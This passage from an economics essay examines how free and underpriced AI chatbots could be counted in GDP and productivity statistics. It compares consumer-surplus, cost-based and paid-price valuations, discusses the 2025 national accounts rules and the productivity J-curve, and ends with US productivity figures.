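Nobody can observe a reservation price, so the result depends on how the researchers estimate it. They drew a straight line through the shares of users who refused each offer and extended it to the amount at which nobody would refuse. They left out the lowest and highest offers, $1 and $1,000, because a few careless answers at the extremes could shift the line a lot. They also report the growth rates under two other choices.

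| Reservation price of Facebook (2003 dollars a year) | How the researchers obtained it | GDP-B growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $780 | Twice the median valuation, a rule from a study of breakfast cereal | 1.84% |
| $2,152 | Line through the answers, without the two extreme offers | 1.91% |
| $8,126 | Line through all the answers | 2.20% |

Real GDP grew 1.83 percent a year, so Facebook added 0.01 to 0.37 percentage points to annual growth. The estimate in the table's middle row is 0.08 points, less than the reported 0.11, because the table accounts for compounding.

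The total income method does not require a reservation price and is easy to apply to AI. The Stanford estimate rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that adds about 0.2 percentage points to a year's growth before adjusting for price changes. With median valuations, as in the Facebook calculation, the surplus would have risen from about $4 billion in July 2025 to $16 billion in March 2026, which would add 0.04 points.

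### Free goods at full value, paid goods at their price

*Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, objects that every good produces consumer surplus, but GDP-B includes it for only a few. Adding Facebook to GDP therefore shows only that growth is higher with Facebook than without it. The blogger would take the size of the difference "with a grain of salt", because people may have come to value some other goods less, and GDP-B would not capture that loss.

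In the earlier example of five possible users, making a $20 chatbot free raises its total value to them by $15, from $90 to $105. But a measure that counts surplus only for free goods would rise by $45, from the $60 that subscribers paid to the full $105. It would fall by $45 if the company brought back the $20 price.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept that the marginal value of a free good, the value of one more unit, can be zero. Someone with unlimited use of a chatbot keeps using it until another question is hardly worth asking. They reply that the person would still need money to give up the whole service, and their method measures that payment. This is a sound way to measure welfare, but national accounts value water, bread and electricity at a price close to their marginal value. A free good entered at its full value to users would therefore be valued much more generously than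 those goods.

They answer the charge of unevenness partly by noting that they cannot go back and measure what people gained from radio or television, but can avoid the same omission for new products. They also argue that traditional work at home, such as cooking, has probably changed much less over time than the use of digital services, so leaving it out distorts a growth rate less than a level. This defence is reasonable for a year in which the surplus from older goods is steady, but it fails when, for example, a price shock wipes out $60 billion of the surplus that drivers get from petrol while AI adds $60 billion.

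A more complete measure would value all goods and services. According to Brynjolfsson, his team has surveyed about 30,000 people on hundreds of items, including 264 ordinary goods and services such as eggs, sports equipment and health insurance. The surplus from 24 categories of digital services came to about $900 a month per person, around 18 percent of average income. His team allows for substitution within a category, say between Google's maps and Apple's, but not across categories. People who gave up chatbots would use search engines more, and vice versa, so the sum of the two separate valuations can differ from what people would lose if both disappeared. A complete GDP-B would need to account for such substitution across hundreds of goods at once.

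### Welfare and production

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also propose dividing GDP-B by inputs to get new productivity measures, called Productivity-B and TFP-B. They write that because GDP is the numerator of the usual measures, a free good raises productivity growth by as much as it raises GDP-B growth. By this reasoning, the 0.2 points for AI would count as missing TFP growth.

TFP is not meant to capture consumer surplus. The surplus on chatbots is not part of a chatbot company's output, just as the surplus on bread is not part of a bakery's. If TFP-B included the surplus on chatbots but not on bread, it would show the chatbot company as more productive than the bakery only because of which products researchers had chosen to value.

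The researchers do not claim that GDP is meant to measure surplus. When critics say that GDP measures production, not welfare, the researchers reply that this is why other measures are needed. Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that she expects an expanded measure to be used alongside GDP, which will stay useful for comparisons across countries and over time. Used this way, GDP-B is an alternative to GDP as a guide to living standards, and it does not imply that recorded TFP is wrong.

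There is a stronger case for treating some of the surplus as production. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite a proposal by Paul Schreyer, an OECD statistician, that households produce their own leisure services when they use free digital goods. They supply the time and equipment and use the app as a tool. On this view, the unrecorded consumption comes from household production that is also unrecorded.

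Counting this surplus as output also raises the problem of unrecorded inputs. The average American Facebook user spent about 240 hours a year on the site, so 202 million users spent some 48 billion hours. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth almost $970 billion, compared with a total valuation of $102 billion. The valuation is what users gain after subtracting the value of their time, so a proper measure of household productivity would need to count the full value of the service as output and the hours as input. Adding $102 billion to market output without adding the hours to inputs gives a figure that measures the productivity of neither households nor firms.

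Some of the rise in the surplus may still reflect better production. The mean valuation rose 27 percent between July 2025 and March 2026, which the Stanford team finds unsurprising given how much the models improved. If the improvement came from the same number of engineers and chips, TFP should rise, and a good price index would record the improvement for paid services. But people can also value an unchanged chatbot more because they have learned to use it, it has become a habit, or their alternatives have got worse. If a tenants' advice centre closes, for example, a tenant will want more money to give up her chatbot, and the measured surplus will rise although the chatbot has not changed.

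## Counting free AI at what it costs to produce

Valuing a free chatbot at its production cost avoids the problem of its measured value changing when an advice centre closes. Statisticians already value the output of government offices this way. Nakamura and colleagues apply the method to free content of every kind in the United States since 1929, from broadcast television and company websites to AI, and deliberately leave out consumer surplus.

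### An exchange without money

Their method uses the barter approach described earlier, in which users give attention and data in return for a service of equal value. National accounts already put a money value on some exchanges like this, such as wages paid in goods.

Take an AI company that sells advertising space to a soap maker. In the standard accounts, advertising space is the AI company's only product. Let *A* be what the soap maker pays for the space and *G* the value of the soap that households buy:

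- AI company: *A* = its labour and capital
- Soap maker: *G* = its labour and capital + *A*

GDP is *G*, and the chatbot's answers appear nowhere. The barter model adds four entries. *H* and *B* are the free answers that households and the soap maker's staff use, and *U* and *V* are the attention and data that households and staff give in return:

- AI company: *A* + *H* + *B* = its labour and capital + *U* + *V*
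- Soap maker: *G* + *V* = its labour and capital + *A* + *B*
- Households: *H* = *U*

The AI company now produces answers as well as advertising space, and it uses people's attention as an input. Households count as small producers of attention who receive answers in exchange. GDP becomes *G* + *H*.

To estimate *H*, Nakamura and colleagues assume that the total value of the free answers equals their cost, which is the advertising revenue that pays for them (*H* + *B* = *A*). If the soap maker pays $10 million and its own staff account for $4 million of the use, *H* is $6 million and GDP rises by that amount.

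A chatbot without advertisements involves only the company and the user, and its answers are again valued at what they cost to produce. Counting them as marketing for the paid version assumes that free users are worth, on average, what the company spends on them. OpenAI may believe that, but most of its users have never paid.

### Why real output rises when money values do not

Because the answers and the attention are worth the same, the barter leaves each firm's value added unchanged in money terms. Real value added can still grow, because producing the answers mostly takes computing, which keeps getting cheaper, while attention takes people's time, which doesn't get cheaper.

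Suppose households in the small economy with $1,000 million of inputs use free answers costing $10 million in each of two years, and nothing else changes. The price of answers falls 41 percent, so the same $10 million pays for 69 percent more of them. The number of users rises 20 percent. In each year, the exchange of answers for attention adds $10 million to both business output and business inputs. At first-year prices, the second year's answers are worth $16.9 million and the attention $12 million. Real value added in business is therefore $4.9 million higher with the same labour and capital, so business TFP rises by about 0.5 percent. The Fisher formula, which also uses second-year prices, gives a little under 0.4 percent.

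The general rule is roughly:

Correction to business TFP growth = (free content used by households / GDP) × (growth in content − growth in attention)

The correction to GDP growth does not subtract the growth in attention, because households produce that attention and the enlarged GDP includes their production. The two corrections can therefore differ a lot. Between 1948 and 1995, television went from almost nothing to the most important leisure activity in the country. Counting free programmes raises GDP growth in those years, but the growth of the audience, which counts as a business input, more than accounts for the gain.

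For AI, the measure of attention is the number of users, which more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who uses a chatbot all day. If the average user spent more time with chatbots over those years, the estimates understate the growth in attention and overstate the growth in TFP.

### From advertising revenue to household consumption

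By this method, American businesses produced $1,489 billion of free content in 2025, about 5 percent of GDP. Advertising paid for $538 billion of it, and the other $951 billion was marketing, which includes company websites and free versions of paid products.

Advertising is easier to measure than marketing, because official surveys record what advertisers pay. Companies do much of their marketing in-house, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate its value from the wages of marketing specialists, scaled up to allow for support staff, electricity, equipment and the profit a company could have made by selling the work. Some of the official surveys stop after 2023, so Nakamura and colleagues use the advertising industry's revenue to extend the series from then on. None of these sources records what an AI company's free tier costs. Most of that cost is computing, so marketing wages are a poor guide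 to it.

They then deduct spending that gives users nothing, such as pay for advertising sales staff. This removes about a quarter of the digital and audiovisual totals and half of the print total.

The last step is to subtract business use, which cancels out in the aggregate. They assign television almost entirely to households, but for AI they rely on the uncertain split described earlier for online content.

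### The size of the correction

The table shows how many percentage points free content of all kinds would add to annual growth. The figures come from the working paper and from BEA's summary of it, *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*.

| Period | Real GDP growth | Business TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–1995 | 0.04 | not given |
| 1948–1995 | not given | 0.01 |
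| 1995–2022 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2015–2025 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2022–2025 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The TFP figure for 1948 to 1995 is doubtful, because in the working paper counting free content slightly lowers TFP growth before 1995. Either way, the effect is close to zero. From 1995 to 2025, the correction to TFP adds up to about 2.7 percent.

AI accounts for only part of the 0.22 points. The rest comes from television, podcasts, web search, video games and company websites, which were already adding to growth before ChatGPT. If the average was 0.15 points for 2015 to 2025 and 0.22 for the last three years, it must have been about 0.12 for the first seven. The contribution has therefore risen by only about 0.1 points since 2022. Nakamura and colleagues think AI is the likely cause of the acceleration.

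Free chatbots can explain only a little of that 0.1. OpenAI's free tier cost about $4 billion to run in 2025, less than 0.3 percent of the $1,489 billion. Even if all its free users were in American households and the price fell 41 percent a year, a service of that size would add only about 0.01 points a year to GDP growth. Free AI from Google, Meta and others would add more. But the AI category also covers content that companies make with AI, and marketing made with AI began to grow rapidly after 2023. Much of the AI effect may therefore come from web pages and videos that companies produce with AI rather than from free chatbots.

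### A price index built on training data

Counting free content adds 0.03 points a year to nominal GDP growth between 2015 and 2025, and 0.15 points a year to real growth. Falling prices account for the 0.12-point difference, which is four-fifths of the real correction, so the result depends much more on the price indexes than on the spending data.

For websites and search, Nakamura and colleagues average two price indexes, one for software that firms write for themselves and one for cloud computing. The combined index fell about 8 percent a year relative to other prices from 1995 to 2017, then levelled off. For AI, they keep the cloud computing index but replace the software index with a measure based on the growth of training datasets, which have doubled in size every eight months, according to industry research.

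A dataset that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, so if the price of AI software falls in proportion, it drops about 65 percent a year. Cloud computing prices have been fairly stable since 2016. The geometric average of a 65 percent fall and no change is a fall of about 41 percent, which matches the published figure. The decline in the price of AI content therefore seems to come entirely from the growth of training datasets.

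This is the weakest step in the estimate, because a price index should track what users get, and the size of a dataset is an input to a model. A chatbot trained on twice as much text does not write a letter to a landlord twice as well. The measure also misses improvements from better training methods, and it has no direct connection to the cost of answering questions, which is most of the cost of the free tier. Nakamura and colleagues apply the same 41 percent to video made with AI, without separate evidence.

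The error could go in either direction. A fall of 41 percent is close to the quality-adjusted estimates of about 40 percent a year by Zhu and by Bontadini and colleagues, but far smaller than Korinek and McKelvey's 94 percent for someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. A free user cannot switch between models on the same service, so a fall of about 40 percent is more plausible for that user than one of 94 percent, even though the reasoning behind it is poor. Nakamura and colleagues expect the decline to slow soon and call all their estimates preliminary.

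The falling price matters even to someone who rejects the barter model, and Nakamura and colleagues point out that their price corrections still apply in that case. If the cost of free answers is already part of the price of soap, better answers give households more for what they spend on soap, so the price index for household spending should fall.

### Weighting by cost or by time

Some writers have suggested far larger corrections because people spend so much time online. By 2025, Americans spent nearly a third of their time there, while free digital content made up about 3 percent of the economy.

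If productivity in free digital content grows 6 percentage points a year faster than in the rest of the economy, giving that content a weight of 3 percent adds about 0.18 points a year to overall TFP growth. A weight of one third adds 2 points, which would be enough to turn a decade of slow growth into one of rapid growth.

The cost weight is the right one for TFP because it reflects how much of the economy's labour and capital goes into free content, and so how much a saving there can free for other uses. If the industry learned to produce the same content with half the inputs, it would free about 1.5 percent of the economy's labour and capital, however many of their own hours people spent reading.

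Time is also hard to price. Nakamura and colleagues separately estimate the value of what people produce when they post on social media without pay. They leave this out of GDP because it is a hobby. Americans spent about 76 billion hours on it in 2016. Those hours would be worth $2.5 trillion at the pay of professional programmers, $1.5 trillion at the average wage, and $113 billion at $1.48 an hour, which is the value of the programmes that television viewers "earn" for each hour of commercials they watch.

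The preferred hourly rate is based on research into Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which found that students who had access in 2004 earned about 1 percent more a decade later. Spread over all the time people spend posting, that gain works out to $2.10 an hour, the rate used to estimate $407 billion of user-generated content in 2025. The highest estimate for 2016 is 22 times the lowest, although both use the same hours.

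### Other ways to value a free chatbot

Coyle and Poquiz list three ways to record free services as household consumption. Statisticians could use the cost of providing the service, ask people to choose between the service and money, or use the price of the paid version. The barter estimates use the first method, and the $172 billion surplus comes from the second.

The third method resembles the way BEA values owner-occupied homes by what tenants pay for similar ones. Poquiz tried it in The Productivity Institute's *Measuring the value of free digital goods* (2024) for three kinds of digital service in the United Kingdom, including video calls, where he used the price of a paid Zoom account to help estimate the value of a free one. Paid versions have extra features, so he used a hedonic regression to separate the value of those extras from the value of the features that free users also get.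 He valued the three services at £7 billion to £25.4 billion in 2020, when households spent £28.6 billion on communications. Including them would have made that year's fall in real household consumption 0.07 to 0.13 percentage points smaller.

About 107 million American users of AI do not pay any of the main providers. Without the adjustment for extra features, the method values their free chatbot use at $20 a month each, or about $26 billion a year. That is more than six times what OpenAI spends on free users worldwide. The adjustment would reduce the $26 billion by an unknown amount.

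The comparison with housing is also weaker than it looks. About a third of American households rent, so rents reflect the choices of a large and varied group. Only about 3 percent of American consumers pay for AI, and they are the ones who value it most. The median user in the Stanford survey would have given up all AI tools for a month in return for about $11, so a price of $20 overstates what the service is worth to most of the people who use it free. If OpenAI raised the price of its basic plan from $20 to $30, the recorded value of free accounts would rise by half even though the service had not changed.

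Valuing the free tier at the paid price could also distort TFP. If that price were several times the cost of production, the free tier would look several times as productive as the rest of the economy, only because statisticians had chosen a high price for it. Valuing it at cost avoids this problem, because nominal output then equals the cost of inputs and any measured productivity gain comes from the price index.

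Coyle and Poquiz warn, however, that when AI can produce a song, an advertisement or a film for almost nothing, the cost of production is a poor guide to its value. The same applies to a free chatbot's answers. As they get cheaper to produce, their recorded value in money shrinks unless people ask for more of them, and any other gain appears in real output only if the price index captures it.

*Free services in the Netherlands* (2022) found that official figures may understate Dutch consumption growth by more than 0.1 percentage points a year, though the estimate is experimental and covers a limited set of goods and activities. The American correction before chatbots was about the same size.

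### The 2025 international rules

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for compiling GDP. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025) has recommended that international organisations consider aligning their other statistical standards with the 2025 edition.

The question of how to treat free services first came up when television spread in the 1950s, dropped out of the debate, and returned with free online platforms, according to the ISWGNA's *Treatment of "Free" Digital Products in the "Core" National Accounts*, a guidance note from the working group of international organisations that oversees the national accounts standard. A UN consultation paper on the subject says that the existing rules already cover free digital products, so the central framework was not expected to change.

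The UN's draft chapter on digital products, *Digitalisation*, explains that a commercial company's output is valued at what customers pay for it, which is zero for a free product, but that the cost of the free product is included in the price of something else. Advertisers pay for a free search engine and pass the cost on to the people who buy their products. The version of the draft that the IMF published says that when software has a free basic version, the price of the premium version includes a mark-up that covers the cost of the free one. Thirteen respondents replied to the UN's consultation on the chapter, and the UN's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* lists no changes to the treatment of free products.

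The reasoning depends on the free and paid products together bringing in enough revenue to cover the supplier's operating costs, which the draft states as a fact. OpenAI's 2025 revenue covered the cost of running its models, but not that cost and research combined. Anthropic's 2024 revenue did not cover even the cost of running its models. When investors cover part of the running costs, the draft's claim that the supplier's total output is not undermeasured no longer holds, because no customer pays for that part.

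The draft also limits which benefits statisticians should try to count. If a free product directly replaces one that households used to buy, the change is a fall in price, and real consumption goes up. But free products often save time or do something that no paid product did. The draft leaves out those gains on the grounds that counting them would require assumptions that are too hard to justify.

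Countries that want to show more can publish an extended account, a supplementary table that does not change GDP. *Recording and Valuing “Free” Digital Products in an SNA Satellite Account* (Heys, Rassier and Taylor) had set out three options for such tables, all of which show households more clearly as consumers of free products. The draft encourages statisticians to compile a table for platforms funded by advertising and users' data. It considers four possible values for the free services: what they cost to produce, what households think they are worth, what households think their lost privacy is worth, and what the platform gains from users' attention and data. It prefers cost, which is the easiest to estimate and the most consistent with how statisticians value data that companies collect for themselves.

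The UN draft and Nakamura and colleagues therefore agree on the value of a free service but disagree on what the user gives in return. In the barter model, users produce a service. In the draft, letting a company collect your data is not production, because you do nothing, so the free answers are a kind of rent that the company pays you for permission. The choice affects whose output goes up. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a free chatbot for households and collects their data:

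| Change ($ million) | Standard accounts | Barter model | UN extended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Company's value added | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Households' own production | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Total output | 0 | +10 | +10 |

Rent is a distribution of income, so the company does not subtract it from its output as it would an intermediate input. Its value added rises by the full $10 million. The level of business TFP would rise too, unless productivity statisticians counted the permission as an input. The formula (*c* − *p*)*q* gives the same correction.

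The draft's view fits a chatbot better in one respect, because someone who types a question and lets the company keep it does no work for the company beyond asking. Watching an advertisement is closer to a service, because the advertiser is paying for the viewer's time. But the draft's extended account covers only platforms that rely on advertising and data. A chatbot with a paid version fits the draft's description of software with a free basic version, for which it provides no extended account, so a statistician who followed the draft might still record nothing for the woman's letter.

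## Underpricing as unrecorded investment, and the productivity J-curve

Valuing a free chatbot at cost treats its answers as household consumption. But a company that serves people at a loss usually hopes that some of them will become paying customers, so one could also call the loss an investment. In theory, unrecorded investment makes recorded TFP too low at first and too high later, a pattern that *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) named after its shape. A period of underpricing followed by higher prices could look similar in the statistics.

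### Reorganising a firm

The theory concerns general purpose technologies, which have uses in most industries. Steam engines, electric motors and computers are the usual examples, and AI may be the latest. Firms seldom gain much from buying such a technology unless they also train staff, write new procedures and rearrange who does what.

In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson compares two uses of the same employees. If they put up an office building, the accounts record it as investment. If they redesign the organisation around AI, the accounts record only their wages, as an expense, although the firm expects to use the new routines for years. Trained staff and new routines are intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form.

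Suppose firms in the earlier example economy, which has $1,000 million of inputs and a TFP of 1, move $30 million of labour for one year from making goods to reorganising around AI. Recorded output falls to $970 million and recorded TFP to 0.970, although the economy has also produced $30 million of intangible capital. The next year the staff go back to making goods, and the new routines add $4 million a year to output for ten years. Recorded output is now $1,004 million. Statisticians still count $1,000 million of inputs, because they do not record the routines as capital, so recorded TFP is 1.004.

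Recorded TFP fell by 3 percent and then rose by 3.5 percent, although the economy's efficiency never changed. If statisticians had counted the routines as output in the first year and as an input worth $4 million a year afterwards, TFP would have been 1 throughout. The firms earned a return of a little under 6 percent on their $30 million.

### The formula

The first version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, gives the error in TFP growth as

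true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (*zI*/*Y*) × (*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>)

*I* is the quantity of recorded investment in the new technology, such as servers, *z* is its unit price, and *Y* is measured output, so *zI*/*Y* is the share of output spent on this investment. λ is what a unit is worth to the firm once it is installed and working, including the training and disruption that went with it. λ/z − 1 is therefore the unrecorded investment that accompanies each recorded dollar. *g*<sub>I</sub> and *g*<sub>K</sub> are the growth rates of the investment and the capital stock. With several kinds of capital, the error is the sum of one such term for each.

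The last bracket determines the sign. Unrecorded investment is missing from output and grows at *g*<sub>I</sub>, while unrecorded capital is missing from inputs and is assumed to grow at *g*<sub>K</sub>. Early on, firms increase their spending much faster than the capital stock grows, so the missing output matters more. Later, spending levels off while the stock is still growing, so the missing input matters more.

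The 2021 article replaced this formula with a slightly different one. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, use the newer version, which comes to

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = θ × (*g*<sub>U</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub> − *g*<sub>A</sub>)

θ is unrecorded investment as a share of output when output includes it, *g*<sub>U</sub> is the growth of that investment and *g*<sub>A</sub> is measured TFP growth. The extra term appears because measured TFP growth describes only the recorded part of a larger total.

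| | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded investment per recorded dollar | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Recorded investment as a share of output | 2% | 3% |
| Growth of investment | 20% | 1% |
| Growth of the capital stock | 4% | 5% |
| Measured TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| True minus measured, 2018 formula | +0.48 points | −0.18 points |
| True minus measured, newer formula | +0.44 points | −0.24 points |

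In the early year, the 2018 calculation gives 1.5 × 0.02 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.0048, so true TFP growth is nearly 1.5 percent. In the late year, it gives 1.5 × 0.03 × (0.01 − 0.05) = −0.0018, so true growth is about 1.3 percent. Measured TFP growth therefore rises by half a point between the two years, while true growth falls slightly.

Under the 2018 formula, the error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, but under the newer one a small overstatement remains, about 0.03 percentage points a year if θ is 3 percent and measured TFP grows by 1 percent.

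### What happened with earlier technologies

Productivity grew slowly at first after earlier major technologies arrived, and then faster, as the J-curve predicts. It took nearly 50 years to respond to steam, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*. It grew by less than 1.5 percent a year for the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine arrived, and then about twice as fast for the decade after 1915. Growth was also slow for some 25 years after computers arrived, before the boom of 1995 to 2005. This pattern doesn't show that the statistics were wrong, because true productivity would have followed the same path if firms took decades to learn to use electric motors.

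Separating the two explanations requires knowing how much firms spent on intangible capital, which nobody records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices, reasoning that investors will pay for a firm's trained staff and routines even if its accounts leave them out. In data on American listed companies from 1961 to 2017, each dollar of ordinary assets is associated with almost exactly one dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated R&D with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on the regression's other controls.

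This hidden value is large but has little effect on recorded TFP growth. Firms have invested in R&D steadily for decades, so spending and the stock probably grow at similar rates and the last bracket is close to zero.

After correcting for the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official figure. Hardware was already in the late phase by then. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides on the same research, estimates that hardware made the official level of TFP only 3.7 percent too low in 2016, and that recorded growth was by then too high. Most of the 15.9 percent therefore comes from software, which was still in the early phase.

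The software result is also less certain. Bounfour and colleagues point out that the American study assumed a range of plausible values for the software multiplier instead of estimating it. They estimated one from data on listed firms in five countries between 2006 and 2020, and found a larger error. Recorded TFP growth in the United States was too low by as much as 1.4 percentage points because of software, and by 1.6 points in 2019 once they added R&D and organisational capital. The errors in France, Germany and Japan were much smaller. In Britain, the correction for organisational capital did follow a J-curve, with recorded growth too low by up to 0.8 points and then too high after 2018.

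They also had no software figures for individual firms, so they applied industry averages to each firm's total assets. When a country's multiplier was below 1, which would imply negative hidden investment, they generally used the estimate for all five countries together instead. They report that setting those multipliers to 1 would not change their conclusions.

Estimates based on share prices have a more basic problem. A company can be worth more than its recorded assets because it has trained its staff well, but also because investors expect it to become a monopoly or are too optimistic. Only the first is capital that statisticians missed. *Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) avoids this problem by using records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure what firms spent on software, R&D, design, training and organisation. Firms tend to make such purchases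 in bursts, so the paper compares firms before and after a burst with firms that had none. It found that recorded TFP was too low by about 3 percent over seven years, with the largest error in small and young firms. That is a large error, since measured TFP was growing by only about 1 percent a year, but it is much smaller than the American estimates for software would suggest.

### How much AI might have hidden by 2017

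In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI was already lowering measured US growth. GDP growth had slowed from 2.72 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17 percent in 2010–2017. The difference, 0.55 percent of a $19.5 trillion economy, was $107 billion. Companies had invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, so explaining the whole difference would have required $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each of those dollars. They thought this was plausible, since earlier research had found up to $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computer capital.

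Chicago Booth reports that AI may have hidden 0.55 percent of output in 2017. The paper makes a weaker claim. It calculates how much output would have to be missing to explain the slowdown, and the calculation works for only one year. Missing investment of $107 billion every year would lower measured growth only in the first year. To lower growth by 0.55 points in each of seven years, the missing amount would have had to keep rising, to about $750 billion by 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that AI can't have caused much of the slowdown in the earlier years.

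### The customer base as an asset

A chatbot company that serves people at a loss fits the early phase well. Statisticians record its inputs but no output, just as they do when a bank retrains its staff. Even the algebra is nearly the same. The error in growth from unpaid services is the rise in their share of output, or roughly

share × (growth of unpaid services − growth of inputs − TFP growth)

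where "inputs" means labour and capital combined. The newer J-curve formula differs only in using the growth of capital alone.

It is less clear what asset the company gets for the money. The closest example in Brynjolfsson and colleagues is a firm that teaches its customers to order online, and they list "customer retraining" among the assets that the firm's books leave out. Those customers save the firm labour on every later order, whereas users of a free chatbot save the company nothing but have a habit that it hopes to charge for.

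The missing output also has to be classified as consumption, if the $10 million spent on engineers and chips produced answers for households, or as investment, if it produced a customer base. The early error is 1 percent of the $1,000 million economy either way, but the choice matters later. Counting the full $10 million as both would turn $10 million of inputs into $20 million of output.

Suppose the company starts to charge $10 million a year, exactly what the service costs, and statisticians treat the payments as real output. Recorded output is then $1,000 million, and recorded TFP returns to its correct value of 1 without rising above it. Now suppose the company can charge $12 million because its users are reluctant to leave. Recorded TFP is 1.002. If the extra $2 million is the return on a customer base that the company paid for earlier, the statistics omit an input, and recorded TFP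 is too high, as it was for the reorganised firms. Ending underpricing produces the second half of the J-curve only if the company later earns more than its current costs.

A company's chances of recovering what it spends on free users depend on how long customers stay. Suppose it spends $10 on each of ten free users, one of them subscribes, and the subscriber pays $60 a year more than it costs to serve them. If 90 percent of subscribers renew each year, the company can expect about $600 from this one, ignoring interest, and the $100 was a good investment. If 30 percent renew, it can expect about $86 and has lost money. Fewer than half of AI subscribers stay with a company for a year, so the second case is closer to reality, and a price rise would drive more of them away. National accounts count something as fixed capital only if producers use it for more than a year, and most of this customer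 base would barely meet that requirement.

Much of what a company gains by attracting free users has no value to the economy as a whole. When it wins a user from a rival by offering more free messages, its future revenue goes up and the rival's goes down. Staff training is different, because a bank that trains its staff does not make another bank's staff worse at their jobs. Free chatbots have probably also taught many people to use AI who would not have learned otherwise. That skill is a real asset, but it belongs to the users, who can take it to any provider. The company does keep users' conversations when they leave, and these are an asset to the extent that it can use them to improve its models. On this view, some of the loss on free users is investment, but probably only a small part.

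The J-curve also differs from underpricing in who spends the money. Firms that adopt AI make most of the unrecorded investment, and they far outnumber AI companies. Brookings describes early-adopting industries as looking weak at first and strong once their new routines are in place. Even if every AI company had charged the full cost of its service from the start, adopters would still have had to retrain their staff, and recorded TFP would still have dipped and recovered.

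But the two errors can overlap in the published estimates. Bounfour and colleagues associate America's hidden investment with software and with platform companies such as Uber. Investors who paid more for Uber than its recorded assets had cost were paying partly for the riders it had won by selling trips at a loss. A regression on market value cannot separate the value of those riders from the value of a well-trained workforce. Adding a separate correction for underpricing to a J-curve estimate may therefore count some of the same losses twice.

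### Telling the two recoveries apart

If recorded TFP growth speeds up over the next few years, either explanation could account for it, but they predict that the improvement will appear in different places.

| What to look at | Adopters' hidden capital pays off | Underpricing ends |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting firms' output from the same staff, machines and AI | Rises | Does not change |
| AI companies' revenue relative to the cost of serving users | Need not change | Rises |
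| Industry where recorded TFP improves | Those that reorganised, such as banking | AI companies |
| Timing | Gradual, years after the spending | Soon after prices or costs change |

Suppose a bank's output rises by $5 million with the same staff, computers and AI bill. The gain appears in banking, and the AI company earns nothing extra. If instead the AI company charges the bank $5 million more for the same service, value added moves from the bank to the AI company and GDP does not change. A recovery in total TFP that comes from pricing therefore has to come mainly from households, whose payments are final spending. If revenue from consumer subscriptions jumped while adopters' productivity did not change, there would be good reason to call it a measured recovery.

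Revenue alone is a poor signal, because it also rises when people use more AI at the same price. The margin over the cost of running the models is a better one, and it is increasingly possible to estimate for publicly traded companies. But the margin can also rise because a free service becomes cheaper to run. In that case the company uses fewer engineers and chips, and recorded TFP rises as they move to other work. This gain is a real improvement in production, even though no price has changed.

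For adopters, Syverson has tried a rough version of the test for the Economic Innovation Group. He compared the rise in each sector's contribution to American labour productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the employment-weighted share of its firms that used AI in 2025. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance, largely because retail productivity growth rose sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit. He thinks it is too early to say where AI is on the curve. His test also uses labour productivity rather than TFP.

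Firm-level data like Belgium's would give a clearer answer. Researchers could find firms that spent heavily on AI training in a given year, follow their output for the next decade, and check whether it changes when AI companies change their prices. The results would be harder to interpret if a firm accepted a higher AI bill because its reorganisation had finally made it more productive. Its output and the AI company's margin would rise together, and researchers could tell which made the other possible only from the order of events.

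## How much of the productivity record underpricing could explain

American productivity growth has risen since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Free and underpriced AI makes recorded output too low, so the underpricing cannot explain that rise. At most, it made the rise look smaller than it was or contributed to the weak TFP growth of 2025.

### The American record

In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson puts US labour productivity growth at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than at the slower rate. The latest reading, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is similar, at 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

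TFP growth has risen by less than labour productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives TFP growth of 0.6 percent a year for 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 percent for 2019 to 2025. Labour productivity growth rose by 0.7 percentage points between the same periods, so TFP accounts for 0.4 points of the increase. Most of the rest came from firms giving their workers more equipment and software.

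The annual labour productivity figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), and the Bureau publishes a matching series for TFP.

| Growth, percent a year | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.9 | −1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

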